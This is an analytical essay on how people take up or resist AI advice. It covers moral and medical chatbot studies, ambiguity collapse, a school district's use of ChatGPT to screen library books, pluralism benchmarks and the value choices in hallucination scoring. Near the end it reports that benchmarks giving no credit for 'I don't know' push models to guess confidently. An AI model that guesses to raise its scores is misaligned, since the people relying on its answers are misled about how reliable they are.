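In the second, larger study, 490 people answered a dilemma before talking to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o secretly instructed to be either useful or useless. When one person asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, it recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. After three exchanges, everyone returned to their dilemma and saw sensible-sounding advice from the first study. People who had used the useless version trusted it much less and said they were less willing to follow it. But the selfish advice moved both groups about 18 points towards the selfish answer.

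This seems to conflict with Dietvorst's finding that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. One possible explanation is that a forecast is just a number, so people have little to judge it by except the forecaster's record. Moral advice includes a recommendation and an argument, and if those look sensible, people may forget about the potted plants. Zonca's participants also made too little use of what they knew about an adviser when judging a particular answer. As a result, they followed good advisers too little, whereas Landes's participants may have followed a bad one too much.

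The third study tested whether the arguments mattered. All 663 participants used the helpful version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish choice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. In the no-reasons condition, it made its recommendation and then restated the dilemma. In the absurd condition, it warned that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at a price of $200.

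The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish answer. With good reasons, it moved them roughly 10 points, but the difference between the two was small enough to be due to chance. With absurd reasons, it moved people about 7 points away from the selfish answer, which the researchers had not predicted. No group answered twice without advice, so some of the movement in every group could have come from thinking again.

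Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI one answer at a time, as long as the advice seems good enough. They cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which adding a short justification to advice about sacrificing someone also failed to make it more persuasive. Their own evidence fits this conclusion, but an argument for taking an extra $100 can add little, because the money is the main reason and participants knew about it from the start. Participants did say that the good reasons raised more new considerations than the other versions. A stronger test would use dilemmas in which the chatbot could point out something important that most people had missed.

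### Medical chatbots and their users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested medical advice with 1,298 people in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to decide what care they would need, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

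Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but people using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right care 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without a chatbot.

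The transcripts show that many of the users never received good advice, so they could not have ignored it. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. On average, about 26 points of the 60-point gap arose because no relevant condition came up. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

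The other 34 points or so, slightly more than half the gap, arose after a relevant condition had come up. Users' failure to take up advice could explain at most these points, and distrust need not account for all of them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

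This selectiveness could only lower participants' scores, because an answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. Someone who copied down everything the model mentioned would have scored about 69%. Outside the experiment, a patient with one correct diagnosis and two wrong ones still has to decide which to act on. The same analysis isn't possible for the choice of care, because Bean and colleagues don't report how often the models recommended the right level of care during the conversations.

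The research also suggests that a large gap can arise without human distrust. The researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, had the full scenario and consulted the same chatbots. This simulated patient named a relevant condition only 60.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the chatbots when they read the scenarios directly.

All three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at medical questions, so users should have fewer wrong suggestions to sort through. But to close the rest of the gap, a chatbot would also have to ask about symptoms the user hadn't thought to mention and make clear which possibility mattered most, as a good doctor does.

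### What people say about chatbots

Surveys show that many people use AI despite doubts about it. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and far fewer expected a positive one. People can expect AI to harm society and still believe a chatbot's answer to a particular question, such as how to remove a stain.

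Questions about health information come closer to measuring trust in the answers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% of adults used chatbots for health, and a quarter of all adults used them to diagnose symptoms. Among these users, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, and 5% found it not too helpful or not at all helpful.

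In an earlier Pew Research Center survey of 5,111 adults, conducted in October 2025, people rated chatbots as less accurate than health care providers. According to Healthcare Dive, 18% of those who got health information from chatbots called it very or extremely accurate, compared with 65% of those who got it from providers. Among frequent users of AI tools, the figure for chatbots was 45%. Good experiences may have increased their trust, or people who trusted chatbots less may have stopped using them.

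People can find information helpful without believing all of it. A patient may value a chatbot for suggesting questions to ask his doctor, and 15% of adults in the June survey used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. Neither survey measured what people did with a particular answer. In Landes and colleagues' first study, people considered the AI less reliable than the philosopher but followed its advice about as much, so a low rating in a survey is weak evidence that people will resist a particular answer.

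General attitudes toward AI may have more effect on whether people consult a chatbot at all. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Attitudes can also matter once people have an answer, since participants in Shaw and Nave's study who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

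### What separates overuse from underuse

Whether people seem to use AI too much or too little depends partly on how accurate the adviser in the experiment is. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that was nearly always wrong about films, so almost any reliance on it was a mistake. Zonca's best adviser was much more accurate than the participants, so most of their hesitation to follow it was a mistake. Someone who gave every adviser the same moderate weight would seem to rely on advice too much in the first experiment and too little in the second.

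That can't explain everything, because the participants also behaved differently. Those answering film questions without payment seem to have copied most of what the AI told them, while those watching dots moved only about a third of the way towards their advisers' answers. One likely reason is that people had already committed to an answer about the dots, but few had any view about the turtle. Logg's result fits this explanation, since people favoured the algorithm less when it competed with their own estimate.

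People who form an opinion before seeing AI advice can still be swayed by it. Participants in Landes and colleagues' second study also answered first, and their answers still changed by an average of 18.5 points out of 100. The studies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of answering first. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and the same AI, and randomly assign half of them to answer before seeing its advice. If answering first simply makes people stick to their answers, it would make them resist good advice as well as bad.

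People probably also discount AI advice less when a question is hard, because they have a weaker opinion to defend. Bogert, Schecter and Watson reported in 2021 that people rely more on algorithms than on other people's answers as a task becomes more difficult. This is sensible if the algorithm answers hard questions better than people do, but some questions are hard for both.

Feedback can make people better or worse at using AI advice. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback and payment, but Dietvorst's participants stopped relying on a good model after seeing its mistakes. To use feedback well, people need to compare the AI's mistakes with their own over many questions, and few people keep such a record for a chatbot.

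People also respond to obvious faults in an answer, as they did to the sentient laptop, but the faults in most wrong answers are harder to see. A patient who is sure that coffee is making his heart skip beats may dismiss a chatbot's correct warning about a faulty valve. If he has no idea what the cause is and the chatbot wrongly blames coffee, he may believe it.

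## How questions with several defensible answers get closed

If a chatbot blames coffee for symptoms caused by a faulty heart valve, a heart scan could expose the mistake. Other questions would stay open even if everyone had the same evidence. A single fluent answer to one of these may be good and still mislead the user about how settled the question is.

### Four reasons a question may stay open

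"Is a faulty valve making my heart skip?" has one right answer, but until a scan provides the evidence, the best anyone can do is give a probability.

In the question "Is the catheter procedure safe?", "safe" could mean that few patients die, that few have any complication, or that the procedure is less dangerous than leaving the heart untreated. The answer may be yes in one sense and no in another, so the patient has to work out which sense he cares about.

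The question "Do I get a lot of skipped beats?" has only one meaning, but "a lot" is vague. No exact number of skipped beats a day separates "a lot" from "not many", so a better heart monitor would not find one. Any cut-off that cardiologists agreed on would be their choice.

Whether to risk a complication to get rid of a harmless but unpleasant heart flutter depends on the patient's values. Two patients with identical hearts and the same beliefs about them could reasonably decide differently.

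The question "Should I have the procedure?" can raise all four problems at once. More research helps only with the missing evidence, and defining the terms helps only with the wording.

A question can also have many right answers that don't compete. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish questions that leave something unspecified, such as which continent is the most diverse, from precise questions with many correct answers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but the leading models they tested gave only Euclid's proof in ten attempts each. A student who sees only that proof misses some useful techniques but doesn't come to believe anything false. Someone who hears only that a certain continent is the most diverse may wrongly think the answer doesn't depend on what one counts.

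### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the debate through which people would otherwise have chosen. They count vague terms as ambiguous, but exclude words with several senses when only one fits the context. Disagreement over values is often involved too, because people who want different things from a word like "fair" will want to define it differently.

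They sort the possible harms into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the thinking they would have done themselves. In an example they borrow from Nguyen, applicants to American law schools used to work out what they wanted from a legal education by reading about the schools' missions and visiting campuses. Once one ranking became dominant, applicants could consult it without asking what "best" meant to them. Students may lose practice at interpretation in a similar way. In a tutorial for a Khan Academy chatbot, someone asks about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, and the chatbot answers that it stands for "my yearning for the past" and the wish to be with Daisy again. The chatbot is evidently speaking as Gatsby, so a student could take this as one character's view, but it is still a neat answer to a question teachers like to leave open. Judges and teachers, who have to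 justify their interpretations, also lose some of the power to settle meanings to the companies that build the models.

An AI's answer can leave out other defensible answers. Someone who asks what privacy is may be told that it means control over one's information, and never learn that others define it as freedom from surveillance. A yes or no can also hide that a case was borderline. The model's choice of answer may also rest on a value judgement, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it normative smuggling when the answer presents that judgement as neutral.

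At the ecosystem level, the effects come from many such answers accumulating. If a model translates a deliberately ambiguous phrase in only one of its senses and later editions copy the translation, readers may forget that the phrase was ambiguous. If many models interpret a word the same way, other interpretations may disappear. If they explain "equality" differently to different users, those users may misunderstand each other. Fixing a meaning can also break up an alliance. The slogan "we are the 99%" united people angry about debt, housing and wages partly because it left open which of these it was about. People who rarely have to live with an open question may also become less able to do so.

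This paper is conceptual, and the support for its claims is uneven. Some studies find that students reason less well when they use AI. The claims about ecosystem harms rest more on analogies, and the main examples of the loss of tolerance for ambiguity are popular articles. The framework also treats both agreement and disagreement between models about a word's meaning as harms. Agreement could be harmful for some words and disagreement for others, but a researcher testing the idea would have to predict beforehand which would happen to each word.

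Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and courts settle meanings all the time. They think models differ because a cheap, always available model can give the same reading to a huge number of users. They also suggest that people treat another person's answer as something to think about, but a model's answer as final. When a court or a medical body fixes a meaning, it does so under its own name and by a known procedure, and others can appeal or publish a rival view.

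The argument from scale looks strongest. A librarian's odd idea of what counts as obscene affects one library, while the same idea in a model could affect every library that consults it. The claim about final words is weaker. Landes and colleagues found that moral advice influenced people about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a philosopher, though their experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The point about procedures holds for courts, but most human advice comes with no right of appeal either.

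Gur-Arieh and colleagues also grant that a model must often pick one interpretation to be useful, and they object only when this causes one of the harms they list. Someone who asks how long to bake a large potato does not want to discuss what "large" means. The choice matters more when different interpretations would lead to different actions, and when the user might well have preferred one the model didn't pick.

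### Library books in Mason City

In May 2023 the governor of Iowa signed Senate File 496, which bars school libraries from holding books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Schools in Mason City had only the summer to respond. *19 books pulled from Mason City school libraries* (Schmidt, 2023) quotes Bridgette Exman, the district's assistant superintendent, as saying it was "simply not feasible to read every book".

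Administrators in an Iowa school district merged several lists of commonly challenged books and kept the ones that people had challenged over sexual content. They then asked ChatGPT whether each of almost 50 titles contained "a description of a sex act" (Pendharkar, 2023, *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban*). The district removed the 19 books for which ChatGPT answered yes, including *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*. Gur-Arieh and colleagues overstate ChatGPT's part when they write that the district screened its entire catalogue this way.

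Exman considered "age-appropriate", another term in the law, "pretty subjective", but told Popular Science, in *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books*, that the test for sex acts was "more objective". She was probably right, because Iowa law already defined the term. The Iowa Legislature's *Sex act*, a section of the state's criminal code, lists the kinds of physical contact that count, and the Legislature's *Senate File 172* widened the list. The question administrators reported asking did not include this definition, so they left ChatGPT to interpret the term itself.

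The definition does not settle what counts as a description. A novel might narrate a rape in detail, mention in half a sentence that it happened, or leave the reader to infer it from the next morning. Reasonable people could draw the line in different places, and the district could not learn from a yes or no answer which books were close to that line.

Popular Science put the 19 titles to ChatGPT again but asked about "explicit or sexual scenes". ChatGPT classed only four as explicit, six as having mature themes that were not necessarily explicit, and the other nine as having little or no explicit sexual content. Because the question was different, the two sets of answers could both be right, but the change shows how much depended on the wording. ChatGPT also answered that *The Kite Runner* had little to no explicit sexual content and, when asked again, that it described a sexual assault.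 Both answers could be true if the book describes the assault without much detail, although Popular Science calls them contradictory. The book would then be the kind of borderline case that a list of 19 titles conceals.

The district did check the answers. Exman had read and taught some of the books, a librarian found nothing surprising on the final list, and the superintendent, Pat Hamilton, checked it against a website where parents review books. These checks could catch a wrong answer about a book's contents but were less suited to deciding what "description" should mean. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the district put *Friday Night Lights* back after press coverage.

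The district already had a procedure for such disputes, in which a committee considers a written objection and makes a recommendation. Deborah Caldwell-Stone of the American Library Association told Pendharkar that the district should have followed that procedure and consulted librarians. Hamilton replied that the district could break the law by keeping a book with a sex act in it, whatever the committee thought of the book's value. He had a point, but the committee could still have discussed whether a particular passage described a sex act.

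People had therefore settled much of the question before anyone used ChatGPT. Legislators had demanded a yes or no, and administrators had chosen the titles and the wording. Even the Bible, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues use as an example of a borderline case, was already decided. *Iowa Lawmakers Hate Reading Books* (Jensen, 2026) notes that the rule about sex acts exempts religious texts. ChatGPT made the remaining close calls, and nobody could appeal to it.

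Opponents could at least challenge the law in court. A federal judge blocked the book rule in December 2023, as the Eighth Circuit (2026) recounts. The Iowa magazine Little Village reports that the appeals court lifted the block in April 2026. The losing side then asked the full court to hear the case, according to op de Beeck (2026), in *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court*. Named judges gave their reasons in public, and people who disagreed could appeal. But the process took more than two years, and the Mason City libraries had to open in the autumn.

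### Judges and ordinary meaning

Judges often have to decide how an ordinary reader would understand a word in a law or contract. In *Snell*, an American insurance dispute, the question was whether "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT. Gur-Arieh and colleagues quote its reply that installing one "can be considered part of landscaping", but say that other prompts produced the opposite answer.

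Supporters of this practice argue that a model trained on huge amounts of text can approximate how most people use a word, perhaps better than a judge's intuition can. They also hope it will stop judges from picking whichever dictionary gives the definition they want. Critics mostly reply that the models are unreliable. If the answer changes with the prompt, a judge could keep rewording the prompt until the model gives the preferred answer.

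Gur-Arieh and colleagues raise a problem that a more reliable model would not solve. Asking a model whether something is "landscaping" assumes that the word has one correct meaning for the model to find. The word could cover changing how a garden looks, maintaining its plants, or altering the land in general. A judge would ordinarily compare these readings, consider the consequences of each, and defend a choice in writing, whereas a model that just answers yes skips the comparison that the case depends on.

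The objection is weaker if "ordinary meaning" is simply a fact about how people use a word, because a model could then estimate the share of readers who would call the trampoline landscaping. But "yes" is a reasonable summary of both 95% and 55%, and a judge would want to know which it was. The ordinary meaning is fairly clear at 95%, while at 55% the judge needs some other reason to rule for one side.

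Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked ChatGPT a more specific question in an animal-cruelty case, whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. Few people would say it is harmless, so a single answer hides less ambiguity. But he was testing whether the danger is common knowledge. A model can answer correctly because vets have written about heatstroke, even if most dog owners have never read about it, so a correct answer is only weak evidence that everybody knows.

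In both cases the court still has to rule for one side. Readers can fairly ask that the reasons come from the judge, not the model. Both judges described their use of ChatGPT in published opinions, so other lawyers could see what they had done and criticise it, whereas most people can't see or criticise the answers in someone else's chat.

### The effective number of answers

Suppose informed people split over three readings of a word, with 55% preferring the first, 30% the second and 15% the third. Ecologists have a way to express how varied such a mixture is, which they use for counting species. If *p* is the share of each reading, then:

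effective number of readings = e^(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

The sum in the exponent, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the next person's reading is. The entropy here is about 0.97, so the effective number is about 2.65. It would be exactly 3 if the three readings were equally popular, but one is more common than the others. If a chatbot always gives the most common reading, the effective number of answers its users see is 1.

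Each answer is defensible on its own. If the chatbot can give only one reading, it will agree with people most often by giving the most common one, which matches the view of a randomly chosen informed person 55% of the time. If it gave each reading as often as people hold it, it would match only 41.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15²). A developer who rewards agreement with a typical rater will therefore push the chatbot towards the most common reading every time.

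Two users who asked the varied chatbot the same question would have received different readings 58.5% of the time, and if they compared answers, they might have realised that the question was open. Users of the other chatbot would always receive the same reading and could easily take their agreement as confirmation. A reply that set out all three readings would avoid this problem for each user without their having to compare answers, but it would be longer.

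### How much variety AI answers show

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to factual claims. The researchers gave 27 language models, released between late 2022 and 2025, 200 prompts on each of 155 topics. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. More complete samples contain more rare claims, so the researchers trimmed the samples to similar completeness before comparing them.

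The variety of claims that models make has mostly increased over time, contrary to a common fear that models are narrowing what people can learn. The effective number of claims per topic was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model in the study, and 3,110 for the first 40 Google results, about 19% more. Models gave more varied claims when they received search results, and smaller models were more varied than larger ones. For five of the eight countries the researchers checked, the models' claims reflected English Wikipedia more than the local-language Wikipedia.

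These figures describe what many users would see collectively, since few people would send a chatbot 200 prompts about the Berlin Wall or read 40 web pages about it. The measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so more variety is not always better.

Variety across many replies can fall while each reply gets better. Models give less varied answers after developers train them to be helpful. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of this apparent loss to the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful material, and to longer replies that combine several answers. Someone who asks only once is better off with a reply that gives three defensible answers than with one that gives one of the three at random.

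A reply meets the standard of Overton pluralism if it includes every reasonable answer to the question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) named the standard after the Overton window, the range of opinions that public debate treats as acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

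In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the views on a question a model's reply covers. They recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three questions from a set of 60, mostly about values and politics. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented them. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a reply as covering a group's view if the group's members rated it at least 4 on average. They found six views, for instance, on whether to tighten gun control or protect gun rights. A reply that covered two of them would score 0.33, even if those two groups included two-thirds of the participants.

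The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1 means covering every view. Covering exactly one view per question would have scored 0.169, which implies that a typical question had about six views and that the models covered two or three of them. Combining the best replies from all eight models would have raised the score to only 0.687.

The threshold is demanding, though, because a reply may mention someone's view in a sentence and still not leave them feeling "mostly represented". When the researchers weighted views by popularity, all but one of the models scored below a hypothetical reply that covered only the largest group. They suggest this may be partly because people in a large group differ about whether a reply represents them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

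A model could score high on coverage by listing every view it can generate, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people support or regard as defensible. If people hold six views and a model lists those six along with six that nobody holds or regards as defensible, its coverage is 100% and its validity is 50%.

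Both problems appear in *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compares essays by people and by five leading models on 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

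This comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. The *Times* invited its writers, and editors assembling a debate have good reason to choose people who will disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument before comparing, which removed any variety within a model. The result is more relevant to someone who would otherwise have read the whole debate than to someone who would have asked one friend.

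Asking the models for diverse essays raised the share of unique main arguments to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. But a typical model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made, and roughly 40% to 52% of its own arguments matched none of theirs. Some of those could be good arguments that the human writers didn't happen to make.

The "deep research" modes of several AI products, which search the web in many steps and write a long report, often present only one side of a debate. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested these modes in August 2025 with 168 questions based on a website that presents arguments for and against contentious proposals. They called an answer one-sided if another model judged that it did not include at least one statement on each side. That standard is easy to meet, but GPT-5's reports were one-sided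 on 54.7% of the questions, Perplexity's on 63.1%, Gemini's on 80.1% and Copilot's on 94.8%.

Some of the questions invited one-sided answers. One asks why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, and a system that lists the reasons has done what the user requested. A knowledgeable person would probably add that many experts reject the premise. GPT-5's reports did not reliably do so, and when the researchers framed the same debate in opposite ways, the reports could be one-sided in opposite directions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief. Such a user may mainly see the views he is least likely to question.

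A report can also use cautious phrases like "may" and "some evidence suggests" throughout and still leave out the opposing case. None of Copilot's one-sided reports received the top rating for confidence, and across the deep research systems at most a fifth of answers were both one-sided and very confident.

### Noticing a missing answer

Measuring what an answer leaves out does not show whether readers notice the omission. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked participants only whether their own view, which they had just written down, was included. Checking for that is much easier than noticing that a view one has never heard is missing. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues based their tests on an earlier study in which experts from several fields tried AI search systems and discussed the systems' faults. Among other things, the experts complained about a lack of balance. So some people notice, at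 least when they know a subject well and a researcher has asked them to look for problems.

An ordinary user may have neither advantage. Researchers could test this by giving people the same question with either one reading or three, then asking how many answers they think informed people would defend. If those who saw one reading usually said "one", the reply would have changed how they saw the question as well as answering it. Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments can't show this, because the colour of a turtle in a film is not a matter of interpretation. People who stopped saying "I don't know" were at least right that an answer existed.

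## Value choices inside an answer

A reply can depend on somebody's values even when the question has one right answer. Suppose the evidence makes it 97% likely that a patient's skipped heartbeats are harmless. A chatbot could tell him they are harmless, tell him to see a doctor, or admit it doesn't know. The best reply depends on both the evidence and how bad each mistake would be.

### How sure is sure enough

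Philosophers argued about the same problem in science in the 1950s. Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists were that their first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough.

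Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. The term comes from Carl Hempel, and *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) develops his work. Hempel insisted that values only help determine how much evidence is enough and are never evidence themselves. For example, a company's wish for its drug to be safe doesn't make the drug any safer.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, took Rudner's argument to show instead that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both. Using the stricter standard for everyone doesn't help, because the monkey then goes without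 a vaccine that was good enough for it. Jeffrey would have the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide whether to use it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 97% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, although he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to each.

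Rudner is right that somebody has to decide when an estimate is good enough to report, but reporting an estimate still isn't equivalent to reporting only a conclusion. If a scientist reports 97% when 96% would have been more accurate, most people who use the number will make the same decision anyway. But if she reports only "safe", nobody can tell whether she was 97% or 60% sure.

Douglas's better objection is that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a conclusion. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, they have to choose how strong a result must be before they count it as a real effect. For any given experiment, they can catch more real dangers only by lowering the bar and accepting more false alarms. They also have to choose a method and decide what to do with doubtful data. A probability that reaches the public already reflects many such choices, which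 the public has no chance to reconsider. Douglas adds that people treat scientists as authorities and act on what they say, so scientists are partly responsible for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument was flawed, but argues that scientific advisers to policy makers still can't avoid value judgements in practice.

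In one way, Jeffrey's advice suits a chatbot better than a scientist. A scientist publishes one result for everybody, whereas a chatbot replies to one person and can ask about his situation. If it tells a patient that his heartbeat is 97% likely to be harmless, he might reasonably do nothing about it, while an airline pilot given the same number might want a test. This works only if the number is about right. And many people who ask whether they need a doctor want advice, so the chatbot, like Steele's advisers, will often have to recommend something.

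Advice on whether to see a doctor needs a cut-off for how likely a serious condition must be to justify a visit. Suppose that missing a serious condition would be 50 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If *q* is the chance that the condition is serious, telling the patient not to worry has an expected harm of 50*q*, and sending him to the doctor has an expected harm of 1 − *q*. The visit is the better advice whenever *q* is above 1/51, or about 2%, so a chatbot using this cut-off would send a patient with a 3% chance to the doctor. Someone who thought a missed condition only ten times as bad would put the cut-off at about 9% and tell the same patient not to worry. The two replies would look like a disagreement about medicine, but they would rest on the same medical facts and differ only in the weight given to a missed condition.

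### When it pays to answer

The choice between answering and saying "I don't know" can come down to a single number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests of language models should state a threshold *t*, between 0 and 1, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for answering is:

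*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats "I don't know" when this is more than 0. Multiplying through by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which is the same as *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*. Adding *pt* to both sides leaves:

*p* > *t*

So the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above the threshold. When *t* is 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, and a model with a 70% chance of being right gains an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points by answering. When *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model would average 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 points, so it should say "I don't know". Its chance of being right is the same in both cases, but the penalty for a mistake is larger, just as a mistake about Rudner's drug was more serious than one about his belt buckles. Marcoccia and colleagues' paid participants, who won or lost 10 cents per answer,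 were scored as if *t* were 0.5.

Most tests of language models in effect set *t* at 0. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. On a test that gives no credit for "I don't know", a guess can only help. They argue that developers who want high scores end up with models that guess, as students do in exams that don't penalise wrong answers.

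The proposal doesn't specify who should choose *t*. Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a mistake would do, but this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept fairly arbitrary thresholds as long as they are stated in the test. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, so one model could be the best at every threshold. Without the threshold, a model that guesses freely will do better on some scoring rules and worse on others. This resembles Jeffrey's doctor and vet, except that here the person asking supplies the stakes and the model applies them.

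People hardly ever tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A patient asking about his heart doesn't type that he wants an answer only if it is at least 95% likely to be right, so he gets whatever level of caution the chatbot's training happened to produce. That level may suit trivia questions better than medical ones.

### What the guessing rates measure

Current models differ a great deal in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, asks 3,000 questions in areas such as health, law and software engineering. It reports a "hallucination rate", defined as:

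wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting, around the time it published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

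The formula leaves out every question the model got right, so 59% is not the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and had a rate of 60% would have given 12 wrong answers, the same number as a model that answered 40 correctly and had a rate of 20%.

The firm's net score adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. It must therefore have answered about 12% wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. So it often guessed on questions it couldn't answer correctly, but there were relatively few of them.

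Subtracting one point per mistake is the same as setting *t* at 0.5. If *t* were 0.9, each mistake would subtract nine points, and the same answers would score about 79 − (9 × 12) = −29, which is lower than the 0 a model would get by refusing every question. This doesn't show how Claude Fable 5.2 would do on such a test, because it might answer fewer questions if its instructions mentioned the larger penalty. But which model is "the most reliable" can depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

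A low rate isn't evidence of knowledge either, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate that Artificial Analysis lists, at 8%.

The firm has to make its own value judgements when it combines these results. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. No experiment could show that these weights are right. When it launched the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding. That seems sensible, because broken code is usually easier to notice than a false fact. A lawyer and a novelist could still want quite different hallucination rates from the same model.

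### The most qualified candidate

In all these cases the value judgement matters because the facts are uncertain, but values can also decide an answer when the facts are known. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks a language model which job applicant is most qualified. "Qualified" could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork, and the model may choose among these without telling the manager.

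Some invented numbers make the hidden choice visible. Candidate A scores 9 out of 10 for output and 5 for teamwork, and candidate B scores 6 and 9. If *w* is the share of the decision that should depend on output, and the rest depends on teamwork, then A has the higher total when:

9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*)

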